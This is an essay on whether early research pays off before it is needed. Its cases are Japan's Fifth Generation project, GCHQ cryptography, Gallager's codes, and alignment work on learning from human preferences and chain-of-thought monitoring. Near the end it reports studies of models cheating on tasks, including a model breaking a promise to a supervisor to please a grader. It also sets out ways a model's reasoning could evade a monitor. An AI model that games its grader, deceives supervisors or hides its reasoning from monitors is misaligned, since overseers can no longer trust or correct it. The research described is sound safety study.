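In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The name "Fifth Generation" placed it after machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors and successive kinds of chip. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. A central institute, ICOT, carried out the research with engineers on loan from computer companies.

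The project relied on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. If the programmer states that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. Each such step is called a logical inference. The planners wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could perform between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

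Logic programming seemed to suit parallel machines because different processors could try different rules at the same time. But Prolog, the main logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. This causes trouble if other processors have already acted on the first rule's result. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains how the project moved to "committed choice", in which the program takes the first rule whose entry condition holds and does not try the others. This made parallel programs easier to run but gave up the automatic search that had been much of the appeal of logic programming.

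The project did well technically. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, who had warned in 1983 that Japan might take the lead in computing, later reported that it had reached 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. He also praised its system for programming parallel machines. But the applications were only demonstrations, and the companies lost interest because customers wanted neither the applications nor the language.

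Ordinary microprocessors became faster and cheaper so quickly that specialised machines could not keep up. In 1992 the government offered the project's software to anyone, but Kahaner notes that much of it needed ICOT's own machines. A two-year follow-on project had to convert it to run on ordinary computers. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story, which said that Japan's persistence, usually a strength, had become a liability.

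The planning committees met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, so carelessness doesn't explain the choice. They also discussed high-performance workstations, which turned out to be much closer to what customers bought. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, defends the decision by arguing that there was no alternative to logic at the time, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". That explains why the planners preferred logic to neural networks, but not why they built the hardware around either. Treleaven also remarks that the plan for Japan's next big computing project was almost the same document with neural networks in place of logic.

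### The defence that it trained people

Supporters of the project have argued that critics judged it by the wrong standard. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) maintain that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that it succeeded as basic research for the whole world. The planning history in Kahaner's report gives this some support, since it describes a shift from catching up with foreign technology to contributing to science. But *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* describes the aim as boosting Japan's computer industry, and the companies' disappointment suggests they had expected products.

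A better defence is that the project trained people. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, makes the fullest case for this, based on a year working there. Engineers from rival companies worked together and used email, which was then unusual in Japanese firms. An unusually large share of them earned doctorates, and several became professors. Tick admits these opinions are unsubstantiated and wonders whether it takes a national project to create such networks.

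Ishikawa says the Fifth Generation project employed around 100 young engineers, which would put the cost at roughly $4 million or more each. According to the New York Times story, it trained hundreds or perhaps thousands. At a thousand, the cost would be about $400,000 each. For comparison, the National Research Council reports that the US government spent $350 million on university research in computer science in 1995, when universities awarded more than 900 doctorates in the subject. Other money also supported those students, but the Fifth Generation was clearly an expensive way to train engineers.

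This defence would also make almost every research programme a success, because nearly all of them train people. A funder should ask whether these people learned more than they would have on a cheaper project or one with better prospects, which nobody seems to have measured.

Most of the early verdicts came from people close to the work. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the FGCS project "an outstanding success", but also said he had shared its leader's vision of logic since 1979. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, were more cautious. They found that the project had spread knowledge effectively, but doubted that it was a model for others.

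### A target is not a need

Clear goals do not explain why two of the programmes succeeded and one failed. The Fifth Generation, the failure, had the most exact target of the three and met it, but nobody outside the project needed 150 million logical inferences a second. Vela Uniform's planners started from a decision that depended on the research, since American negotiators could not accept a ban on underground tests without some way to detect them. The vaccine researchers also had a definite problem to solve, because spikes that changed shape were spoiling their vaccines.

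Even a real need may not be enough if only one customer has it, as with the Orange Book. A funder should therefore ask who will use the result, what they will do differently, and whether they will still want it if it arrives late or costs more than planned.

The programmes also differed in how much they relied on correct predictions. Seismologists could use the network whether or not a treaty followed. The two prolines worked in a virus that nobody had seen in 2017, and mRNA can carry instructions for almost any protein. By contrast, ICOT's processors, language and software depended on one another, and most of their value depended on logic programming becoming the usual way to build AI.

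America responded to the Fifth Generation with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It won the money partly by invoking the Japanese threat. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a 2002 history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, calls the results mixed. The programme made a similar bet on expert systems, which apply rules written by people, and this largely failed. The planned hardware arrived, but the expert systems did not scale up to use it.

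But DARPA had spread its money more widely. It supported a service called MOSIS, which combined chip designs from many researchers into one batch and sent back working chips within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year. Designers of several competing kinds of computer used it, so DARPA did not have to predict which would succeed. The programme's self-driving vehicles were slow and easily confused, but the review traces Waymo back to them through DARPA's later races.

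*ARPA and SCI* concludes that a funder usually can't make a technology work before it is ready, and does better by filling gaps around technologies that are already maturing. This conclusion fits the computing cases better than the vaccine work. Karikó and Weissman spent years on a method that few people thought was maturing, and a funder following this advice would probably not have supported them.

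### Who pays for upkeep?

Despite Vela Uniform's success, the Defense Department began to withdraw support for its network after 1967, and the civilian agencies that took over never received enough money to make up the difference. By the mid-1970s, three quarters of the stations had not had a maintenance visit in five years. A National Academies panel asked for at least $860,000 a year, but the White House budget office had just removed the network from the budget request.

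That sum was about 5 per cent of what the stations had cost to set up. The panel was asking for money and so had a reason to stress the danger, but its account of the cause is convincing. The agency that had once needed the network no longer needed it, and the scientists who now relied on it had no budget of that size.

SARS research stopped for a similar reason when the outbreak ended, and CSIRO broke up the seL4 team just when its results had become useful to others. Maintenance is easy to cut from a budget because skipping it for one more year rarely causes visible harm. A funder who expects to need a method in twenty years can't assume that current interest will sustain it, and should probably set aside money for upkeep at the start.

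A seismometer can survive some neglect, but a research team that has dispersed can't easily resume its work. The vaccine researchers avoided this problem because they moved from RSV to MERS and Zika, which kept their skills current until the new virus appeared.

### The programmes nobody remembers

Three programmes are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. Survivorship bias affects both how often preparation seems to pay off and what seems to make it work.

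Suppose governments start 100 programmes of this kind, and 20 succeed. Historians write about 15 of the successes but only 4 of the 80 failures. Someone who reads all 19 histories will see a success rate of 79 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent. If all 15 famous successes had a clearly specified need, that will seem to explain why they succeeded, but it made little difference if most of the forgotten failures had one too.

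The failures that people remember are also unusual. The Fifth Generation is famous because it was large and alarmed other governments. A small programme that prepared for a shift that never came would leave a few reports and no books. The vaccine estimate of $337 million also leaves out failures. It counts money traced back from a successful vaccine, not what the government spent on approaches that led nowhere, so it understates the cost of being prepared for whichever virus came next.

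In *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts tried to find comparable cases systematically. It looked for efforts to reduce an unfamiliar risk that began at least fifteen years before the expected event, with little support from leading scientists and few chances to learn from feedback. It also rightly asked whether successes are scarce because people rarely make such efforts or because they usually fail at them.

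The AI Impacts page has only four examples, all about nuclear weapons, and they are too closely related to settle the question. Three involve the physicist Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts also required that a response be useful only against the predicted danger, which would exclude a seismograph network or a general method for stabilising spikes. We can learn little from such a sample about enabling research, which may be a good bet because it is useful for other purposes.

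A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the results were known, such as every programme that a defence or health agency justified by a future need in a single decade. The list should also include rejected proposals, because some of the needs they anticipated will have arisen anyway, and those cases show what happened without the agency's money. The researchers would define success in advance, follow every case for the same period, perhaps thirty years, and count the full cost, including upkeep.

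They would also need to separate bad decisions from bad luck. A vaccine for a virus that never spreads may have been a sensible purchase, just as fire insurance is sensible for a house that doesn't burn down. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how likely the event seemed at the time, and agencies seldom write down a probability.

Even good access to the files might not settle the matter. According to a paper quoted in *ARPA and SCI*, Roland and Shiman are the only academic researchers to have had internal access to DARPA's archives, and their access was incomplete. They asked people from the Strategic Computing programme to name one programme document that a historian could take at face value, and nobody could think of any.

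## Would the work have been redone in time anyway?

Early funding achieves little if somebody would have reinvented the method once people needed it. Akira Nakashima reinvented Boole's algebra for relay circuits in about two years without having heard of Boole. If most cases are like this, a funder can spend the money on something else until the need appears.

Sociologists have defended a strong version of this view for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this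 view, even when only one person made a discovery, others would have made it later if they had not been beaten to it.

Merton's claim is hard to test because once a discovery is published, the people who might have rediscovered it read about it and work on something else.

### How often two people find the same thing

A list of independent discoveries shows that they happen, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looks for studies that start from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit finished protein models in a shared database before publication, two or more teams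 had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. For American patents, the figure is at most 0.02 per cent.

Clancy then asks what would happen if the original researcher gave up. If someone else has a chance p of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰.

| Chance of discovery each year | Chance that nobody makes it in 20 years | Average wait |
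|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

The 10 per cent row is Clancy's guess for an idea that people can see is important. Such ideas attract more competition. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, all of them famous. In 105 cases, more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a design that might have worked, and in 72 of these, more than one had succeeded or come close. Both shares are far above 3 per cent, but they don't support the claim in Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent "almost all" significant technologies at nearly the same time.

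Enabling research often looks unimportant when it is new, and Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. That is a reason to use the lower rates, but the yearly chance of reinvention can jump when a need appears and more people start looking. An idea that nobody would have found again in 1970 might take two years to reinvent in 1995. The best evidence on this comes from work that later researchers could not have copied, because it was secret or they had never heard of it.

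### Public-key cryptography in secret

In the 1960s, Britain's armed forces had trouble distributing secret keys. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wondered whether they needed to. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), he was inspired by a wartime idea from Bell Telephone's laboratories, in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the receiver knows what the noise was and can subtract it, so the sender needs no secret.

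Ellis showed in January 1970 that encryption could in principle work in the same way. In November 1973 a colleague, Clifford Cocks, found a practical method, a variant of what became RSA. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon described a second one. GCHQ did not make this work public until December 1997.

Outsiders rediscovered all of GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography within a few years, so its head start made no difference to anyone outside government. Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, nearly seven years after Ellis's report, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman developed RSA less than four years after Cocks's work. Merkle had also worked out a way for strangers to agree on a key.

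This strongly supports Merton, but GCHQ had a reason to publish these papers because the idea had become famous. If its files also contain good ideas that nobody has reinvented, we wouldn't know about them.

The agency made little use of its lead. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, it was unsure that the method was foolproof. In late 1977 Ellis wrote that possible applications were still under consideration, and that many people worried about impostors. Williamson admitted in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that the system's security depends on nobody discovering a good way to break it. People usually gain confidence in such a system by letting many others try to break it, which a secret agency could not do.

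### Gallager's codes

Coding researchers largely forgot low-density parity-check codes for over thirty years, although the codes were never secret. They correct errors in messages sent over a noisy channel, such as a radio link. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every such channel has a maximum rate at which data can get through with almost no errors. His proof showed that codes close to this limit exist, but it did not provide a practical one.

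Most codes add check bits to the message. An example in Gallager (1963), in *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, has four message bits, x1 to x4, and three check bits:

```
x5 = x1 + x2 + x3
x6 = x1 + x2 + x4
x7 = x1 + x3 + x4
```

Here a sum counts as 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. The message 1011 gets the check bits 0, 0 and 1, so the sender transmits 1011001. Suppose noise changes the first bit and 0011001 arrives. All three equations now fail. Only x1 appears in all of them, so if only one bit changed, the receiver knows it was x1.

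Getting close to Shannon's limit takes blocks of thousands of bits, which may contain hundreds of errors. In a typical long code, each equation involves about half the bits, so a failed equation hardly narrows down which bits are wrong. In a doctoral thesis finished at MIT in 1960, Robert Gallager proposed keeping the equations sparse. However long the block, each equation contains only a few bits, perhaps six, and each bit appears in only a few equations, perhaps three.

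This allows the receiver to decode by repeated guessing:

1. For each bit, estimate from the received signal how likely it is to be 1.
2. For each equation, use the estimates for the other bits to work out how likely each bit is to be 1.
3. Combine the results from all the equations that contain a bit with the signal itself, to get a better estimate for that bit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every equation holds, or give up after a fixed number of rounds.

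For example, suppose an equation requires bits A, B and C to add up to an even number. B has a 10 per cent chance of being 1, and C has an 80 per cent chance. A must be 1 if exactly one of the others is, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent. The signal alone gave A a 40 per cent chance of being 1, and a second equation gives it an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the three sets of odds gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.74/0.26 × 0.8/0.2 ≈ 7.6, or an 88 per cent chance that A is 1. The receiver changes its guess for A from 0 to 1, and can use the new estimate to improve its estimates of other bits.

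The receiver could count the same evidence twice. David Forney, who also worked on these problems at MIT, compares this in MIT News to a rumour that seems more credible each time the same few people repeat it. To reduce this risk, the receiver leaves out an equation's own contribution when it sends an estimate back to that equation. Sparse equations also help, because a piece of evidence can pass through many bits before it returns to where it started.

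### Thirty years on the shelf

Gallager tested the method on an IBM 7090, one of the fastest computers available, but had so little computer time that he could study only fairly noisy channels. MacKay and Neal (1996), in *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, estimated that decoding took about 800 operations per bit. An IBM 7090 could do roughly 100,000 such operations a second, so it could decode about 125 bits a second. An experimental decoder for a rival code was already handling 7,500 bits a second on a telephone line. Matching that rate would have taken sixty IBM 7090s, and a faster radio link would have needed thousands, the figure the National Academies give.

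Codex was founded in 1962 to sell codes by Gallager and James Massey. It built hundreds of decoders for simpler codes but, according to Costello and Forney's history *Channel Coding*, never seriously considered making one for the sparse codes.

Costello and Forney find the neglect of the 1960s and 1970s easy to understand, but not the neglect that followed. In 1981 Michael Tanner extended Gallager's work and pointed out that the decoding would suit chips that do many calculations in parallel. Researchers largely forgot that paper too. Low expectations were probably part of the reason. Gallager thought people might have assumed that a rival family of codes was better in practice. In *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices*, MacKay (1999) recalls a widespread belief that practical codes could not get past a certain rate well below Shannon's limit. Gallager himself told MIT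 News that he had only "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were.

The belief collapsed in 1993, when Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, and Alain Glavieux presented *turbo codes*. These encode the message twice, the second time in scrambled order, and two decoders improve each other's estimates. Many in the field assumed the results were wrong, but other laboratories confirmed them within a year. Turbo codes needed about 17 per cent more signal power than the theoretical minimum, and the code NASA had used since the 1970s needed about 45 per cent more than turbo codes.

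David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, and Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist in Toronto, then invented sparse codes of their own, generalised them, and realised that they had reinvented both Gallager's codes and the decoding method. Daniel Spielman at MIT independently found similar codes at about the same time. By 2006 the codes were in standards for satellite television and fast Ethernet. Lynskey, in *LDPC Codes*, lists Wi-Fi and 5G among their later uses. The codes lay dormant for more than forty years, counting from Gallager's thesis to the first of these standards.

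### What the thesis added

Gallager's thesis seems to have added very little to the codes' eventual success. Two groups had the idea without it, and turbo codes had already shown that it was possible to get close to Shannon's limit. The thesis did supply some proofs that nobody had to repeat, and it made the basic method unpatentable. Dated publications can also help in challenging later patents. *Declaration of David J.C. MacKay* establishes when several papers from the 1990s appeared, for a satellite company that was challenging four patents on related codes. But MacKay and Neal published openly too, so the method might have stayed free of patents without Gallager.

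Early coding research as a whole was still necessary. Turbo codes combined a type of code from 1955 with a decoding procedure from 1974, and MacKay and Neal knew a similar way of passing probabilities around from artificial intelligence research. Researchers could make up for one missing thesis because a large, active field had supplied nearly everything else. A funder can safely skip one project on these grounds, but not every project in the field.

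The thesis also didn't shorten the engineering. After MacKay and Neal's paper, it took about a decade of work to get the codes into many standards. Researchers found that the codes improved if some bits appeared in more equations than others, developed ways to calculate the best mixture, and looked for more regular patterns that would suit short messages and cheap chips. Someone who had funded this work in the early 1980s might have brought better codes into use ten years sooner.

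### What takes longer to replace

A group of trained people takes much longer to form than an idea, which one person can have in an afternoon. Clancy describes how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow over four decades, while American mathematicians, largely cut off by the Cold War, did far less work in the same subfields than one would expect given their numbers. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had remained unsolved despite twenty years of attempts. The overall loss is less clear, since the total number of mathematical papers and their citations changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed.

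Standards take a long time because competing companies have to agree on them and then replace equipment. Tools used to take a long time too, but AI is changing that. In eleven days, AI agents wrote several times the volume of Lean's library, though they relied on its definitions.

Evidence that a cryptographic scheme is safe takes time because it comes from the scheme surviving years of attacks. If nobody had worked on public-key cryptography until online shops needed it, someone would probably have found RSA within a few years, but shops might also have adopted the knapsack scheme before anyone broke it, which would have done harm without causing a delay. AI can now speed up some of this testing, as the attack on HAWK showed, but a scheme that has survived one month of attacks by a few models has still faced fewer kinds of attacker than one that has survived twenty years.

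Records of events are the hardest to replace, because nobody can go back and measure last year's earthquakes, no matter how much a funder spends or how fast AI makes research.

### The delay test

For any piece of early work, a funder can ask how much later the usable result would have come without it, and what the delay would have cost. Let N be the year when the need and all the missing complements are in place. Let E be the year when the method is ready for use if someone does the early work, and W the year when it is ready without that work. Nobody benefits before N, so

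delay = max(W, N) − max(E, N)

Suppose a method is first needed in 2000 and early work has it ready by 1985. If others would have had it ready by 1995, there would have been no delay without the early work, so the ten-year lead was worth nothing. If they would have started only in 2000 and taken eight years, the delay would have been eight years. If each year without the method costs $50 million, the early work saved $400 million. If people would have adopted something unsafe without the early work, the funder should add the cost of that harm to the savings.

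W is a guess about something that did not happen, but it can be a reasonable one. It depends on how many people could do the work today, whether they would notice the need, and how much of the work must be done in sequence. A method that any of a thousand competent engineers could rebuild in a year deserves a low priority. If the method also needs a standard and a decade of attempted attacks, W could easily be fifteen years after the need.

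Without Gallager's thesis, there would have been little or no delay, because MacKay, Neal and Spielman would have done their work at about the same time. A delay would also have mattered little, since turbo codes were already within 17 per cent of the minimum power. The thesis was cheap, so little money was wasted.

Revisiting the thesis in about 1980, which nobody did, scores much better on the same test. NASA's decoder of the 1970s was about as complex as a turbo decoder, so computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, at least for space missions. When the Galileo spacecraft's main antenna failed to open on its way to Jupiter, engineers had to reprogram its computers with an elaborate new code to make up for the weak signal, and they would have welcomed a better one. Retrying old methods on new machines every ten years or so would take a few months of a researcher's time per method,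 and funders wouldn't have to predict which would succeed.

The archive of American nuclear tests is the opposite case. The early work was the extra effort of measuring the explosions in detail and keeping the results, since the government wanted the explosions anyway. N was 1992, when testing stopped and the laboratories needed data to check their computer codes. Without the records, they could have got the data only by testing again. Even fifty replacement tests at ten a year would have taken five years, and the laboratories could not have started while the halt lasted, so W had no definite date. The United States would have had to either keep weapons that nobody could vouch for or resume testing.

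Much of that value depended on the ban. If testing had continued, the laboratories could have replaced poor records with new measurements, and the delay would have been short. A funder in 1980 could not have known that the tests would stop in 1992. But if careful records added 1 per cent to the cost of a test, even a fairly small chance of a ban made them worth paying for, because they could not be made once testing stopped.

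## Has alignment research already had cases of this kind?

Alignment research also has examples of work done before it was needed, mostly by years rather than decades. Four have enough history to examine: training AI on human preferences, overseeing a model's written reasoning, breaking a neural network's activity into simple parts, and a theory of how an ideal reasoner should treat unproved mathematical claims. They are not a fair sample, since all four are well known in the field. The delay test is also less conclusive here than it was for Gallager's codes, because nobody yet knows how much any of these methods will matter for safety.

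### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and gets a numerical reward for doing well. This works for a game that keeps score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly. A person could judge every attempt, but training can take thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for people to judge.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict what people would say:

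1. The program acts, and the software picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one.
3. The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the software adjusts the model until its scores predict people's choices well.
4. The program learns to get high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

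If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person picks the first clip. If the person picks the second clip instead, the software lowers R₁ and raises R₂. The formula dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings, which turn a difference in points into a chance of winning.

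People had to judge less than 1 per cent of the program's behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, without anyone writing a reward function for backflips.

Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, on systems that could move in only four independent ways. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to make the method work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

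In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. He expected the method to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the work of systems that know more than they do. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong later. He wanted to show that it was practical so that people would start on the harder problem of supervising systems that know more than they do.

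A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 did not look good enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first language-model project of this kind in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

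That November, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods and slightly different data. The dormant period therefore lasted about five years counting from Christiano's paper, or ten counting from Akrour's.

### Did it help safety or sell products?

People still argue about whether the human feedback research behind InstructGPT should have happened. Some safety researchers think it mainly made AI profitable sooner. In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because people had not realised how good language models already were.

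Christiano had seen only modest differences between two models OpenAI had released, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a close successor trained with a reward model. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so badly that the critic thought it commercially useless. But it was a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and another commenter blamed poor training data.

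By the end, Christiano and the critic were closer than they had seemed at the start. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while the critic put the delay at eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates are little more than intuition, and they cover the effect of the whole product, not just the part that came from human feedback.

Christiano's best defence is that "RLHF was definitely going to be done sooner or later". This is plausible, given the earlier papers and the obvious demand for models that follow instructions. But it also means safety research deserves less credit for RLHF, because if others would soon have done the work, alignment researchers only did it earlier.

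Christiano says that the head start let people begin on the next steps, but concedes that most of those steps did not work well with models the size of GPT-3. One was debate, in which AI systems argue to help a person judge who is right. He had expected it to work with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. In the meantime, researchers could have worked on something better suited to small models. The missing complement was a larger model, and alignment researchers had no reason to speed up its development.

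Of the four cases, this one came closest to going to plan. Christiano deliberately worked on the method before it had much commercial value, and developers adopted it largely because it was cheap and made products better. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might never adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning one that is very expensive or makes performance much worse. Without the 2017 paper, someone would probably have produced a usable version within a few years.

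### Pleasing the grader

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and solve problems, with an automated grader scoring the results. The 2017 work could not answer whether a model trained this way learns to do what people want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. The first copy should be more honest if the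 model follows its developers, and the second if it follows the grader.

They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
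|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when its training documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also followed the grader's invented style preferences more often than the early ones, though the strength of the trend varied. In a simpler case, from a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

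The comparison is well designed because it rules out the possibility that the documents simply made honesty or dishonesty more prominent. But it covers one training run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and that run included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. The comparison also does not test human feedback directly.

The experiment strengthens one part of Christiano's case, his argument that researchers would learn more about such failures by building the systems than by predicting what would go wrong. It needed a model that had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so nobody could have run it in 2017.

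### Reading what a model writes down

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, offered $1.2 million for a dataset for training a language model to write down its thoughts before answering. Language models of the time usually went straight from a question to an answer. MIRI wanted people to be able to watch the model plan and change the result by editing the plan (MIRI, 2021).

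MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project asked writers to produce text adventure games, in which a player types an action and a storyteller describes what happens next. The writers also had to record what the storyteller was thinking. For example, when the player hears a shout, the writer notes that a student has just found a zombie. Each game would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, which MIRI expected to take a skilled author two months. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and $1 million for the next hundred.

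Other alignment researchers, including Christiano, had already proposed methods that depended on people being able to read an AI's thoughts. Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's announcement, had little hope for such plans but wanted evidence. MIRI had first tried the project in private, partly because it suspected that written thoughts might make models more capable. It made the project public when progress was too slow.

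Meanwhile, other researchers found that they could get existing models to reason in writing by asking them to or by showing them a few examples, so the adventure games were no longer needed for this. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into safety research, proposed using this written reasoning to supervise models, an approach she called "externalized reasoning oversight".

MIRI closed the project in May 2024. It wrote in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had found neither the dataset nor the project leader it was looking for, and that a dataset useful in 2022 might no longer be useful if it arrived two years late. Four months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long *chain of thought* before they answer.

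*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why this development was lucky for safety. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed number of layers and cannot go back down. To carry out a longer sequence of steps than these layers allow, the model has to write text and read it back. On a hard enough problem, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the text.

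Developers usually rewarded only the final answer, so training put little pressure on models to make their chain of thought look innocent. Models that were about to cheat on a task sometimes wrote "Let's hack" first. A second program can read the chain of thought and block the action or ask a person to check it.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile, for several reasons:

- With more reinforcement learning, the text could drift away from ordinary English.
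- If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless reasoning and still do harmful things.
- A new design could let models reason at length without writing anything.
- Some harmful actions may need too little thought to leave a trace.

They asked developers to measure how much a monitor could learn from the text, publish the results and consider them before releasing a model. The method works less well on newer models, which can do much more without writing down their reasoning, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can preserve some of the method's value by training models for monitorability.

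MIRI deliberately pursued its idea early, but it was luck that models with readable reasoning came along. Companies built reasoning models because such models solved harder problems, and would have built them even if no alignment researcher had ever asked to see a model's thoughts. The dataset had no visible effect on the companies.

The early work on what to do with such reasoning has lasted better. By July 2023 Lanham had published ways to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, for instance by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Korbak and colleagues still recommended such tests two years later. Had the tests not existed, somebody would have invented them after o1 appeared, perhaps within months, but that delay would have mattered because developers were already deciding whether to reward models for reasoning that looked good.

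### A formula for vision, reused on neural networks

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why cells in the brain's first visual area respond to short edges at particular angles. They guessed that the brain describes each scene with as few active cells as possible. To test this, they had a computer learn a set of patterns, or dictionary, from small patches of nature photographs. It looked for the patterns and strengths that made this quantity as small as possible:

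E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

I is the brightness of each pixel, φᵢ is a pattern, and aᵢ is how strongly the patch uses it. The first part adds up the errors in the reconstructed picture. The second, one of several versions they tried, is a penalty for using patterns, and λ sets its size. Suppose the computer can rebuild a patch equally well from one pattern at strength 3 or from four patterns at strength 1.5 each. The penalty is 3λ for the single pattern and 6λ for the four, so the computer picks the single pattern. After training, the dictionary consisted mostly of short edges, much like those the brain cells respond to.

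Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, had a similar problem. A single artificial neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation was that a network has more concepts than neurons and represents each concept by a combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active at once, which the 1996 formula also assumes. Researchers could therefore apply the formula to the activity of neurons instead of pixels and look for a dictionary of concepts.

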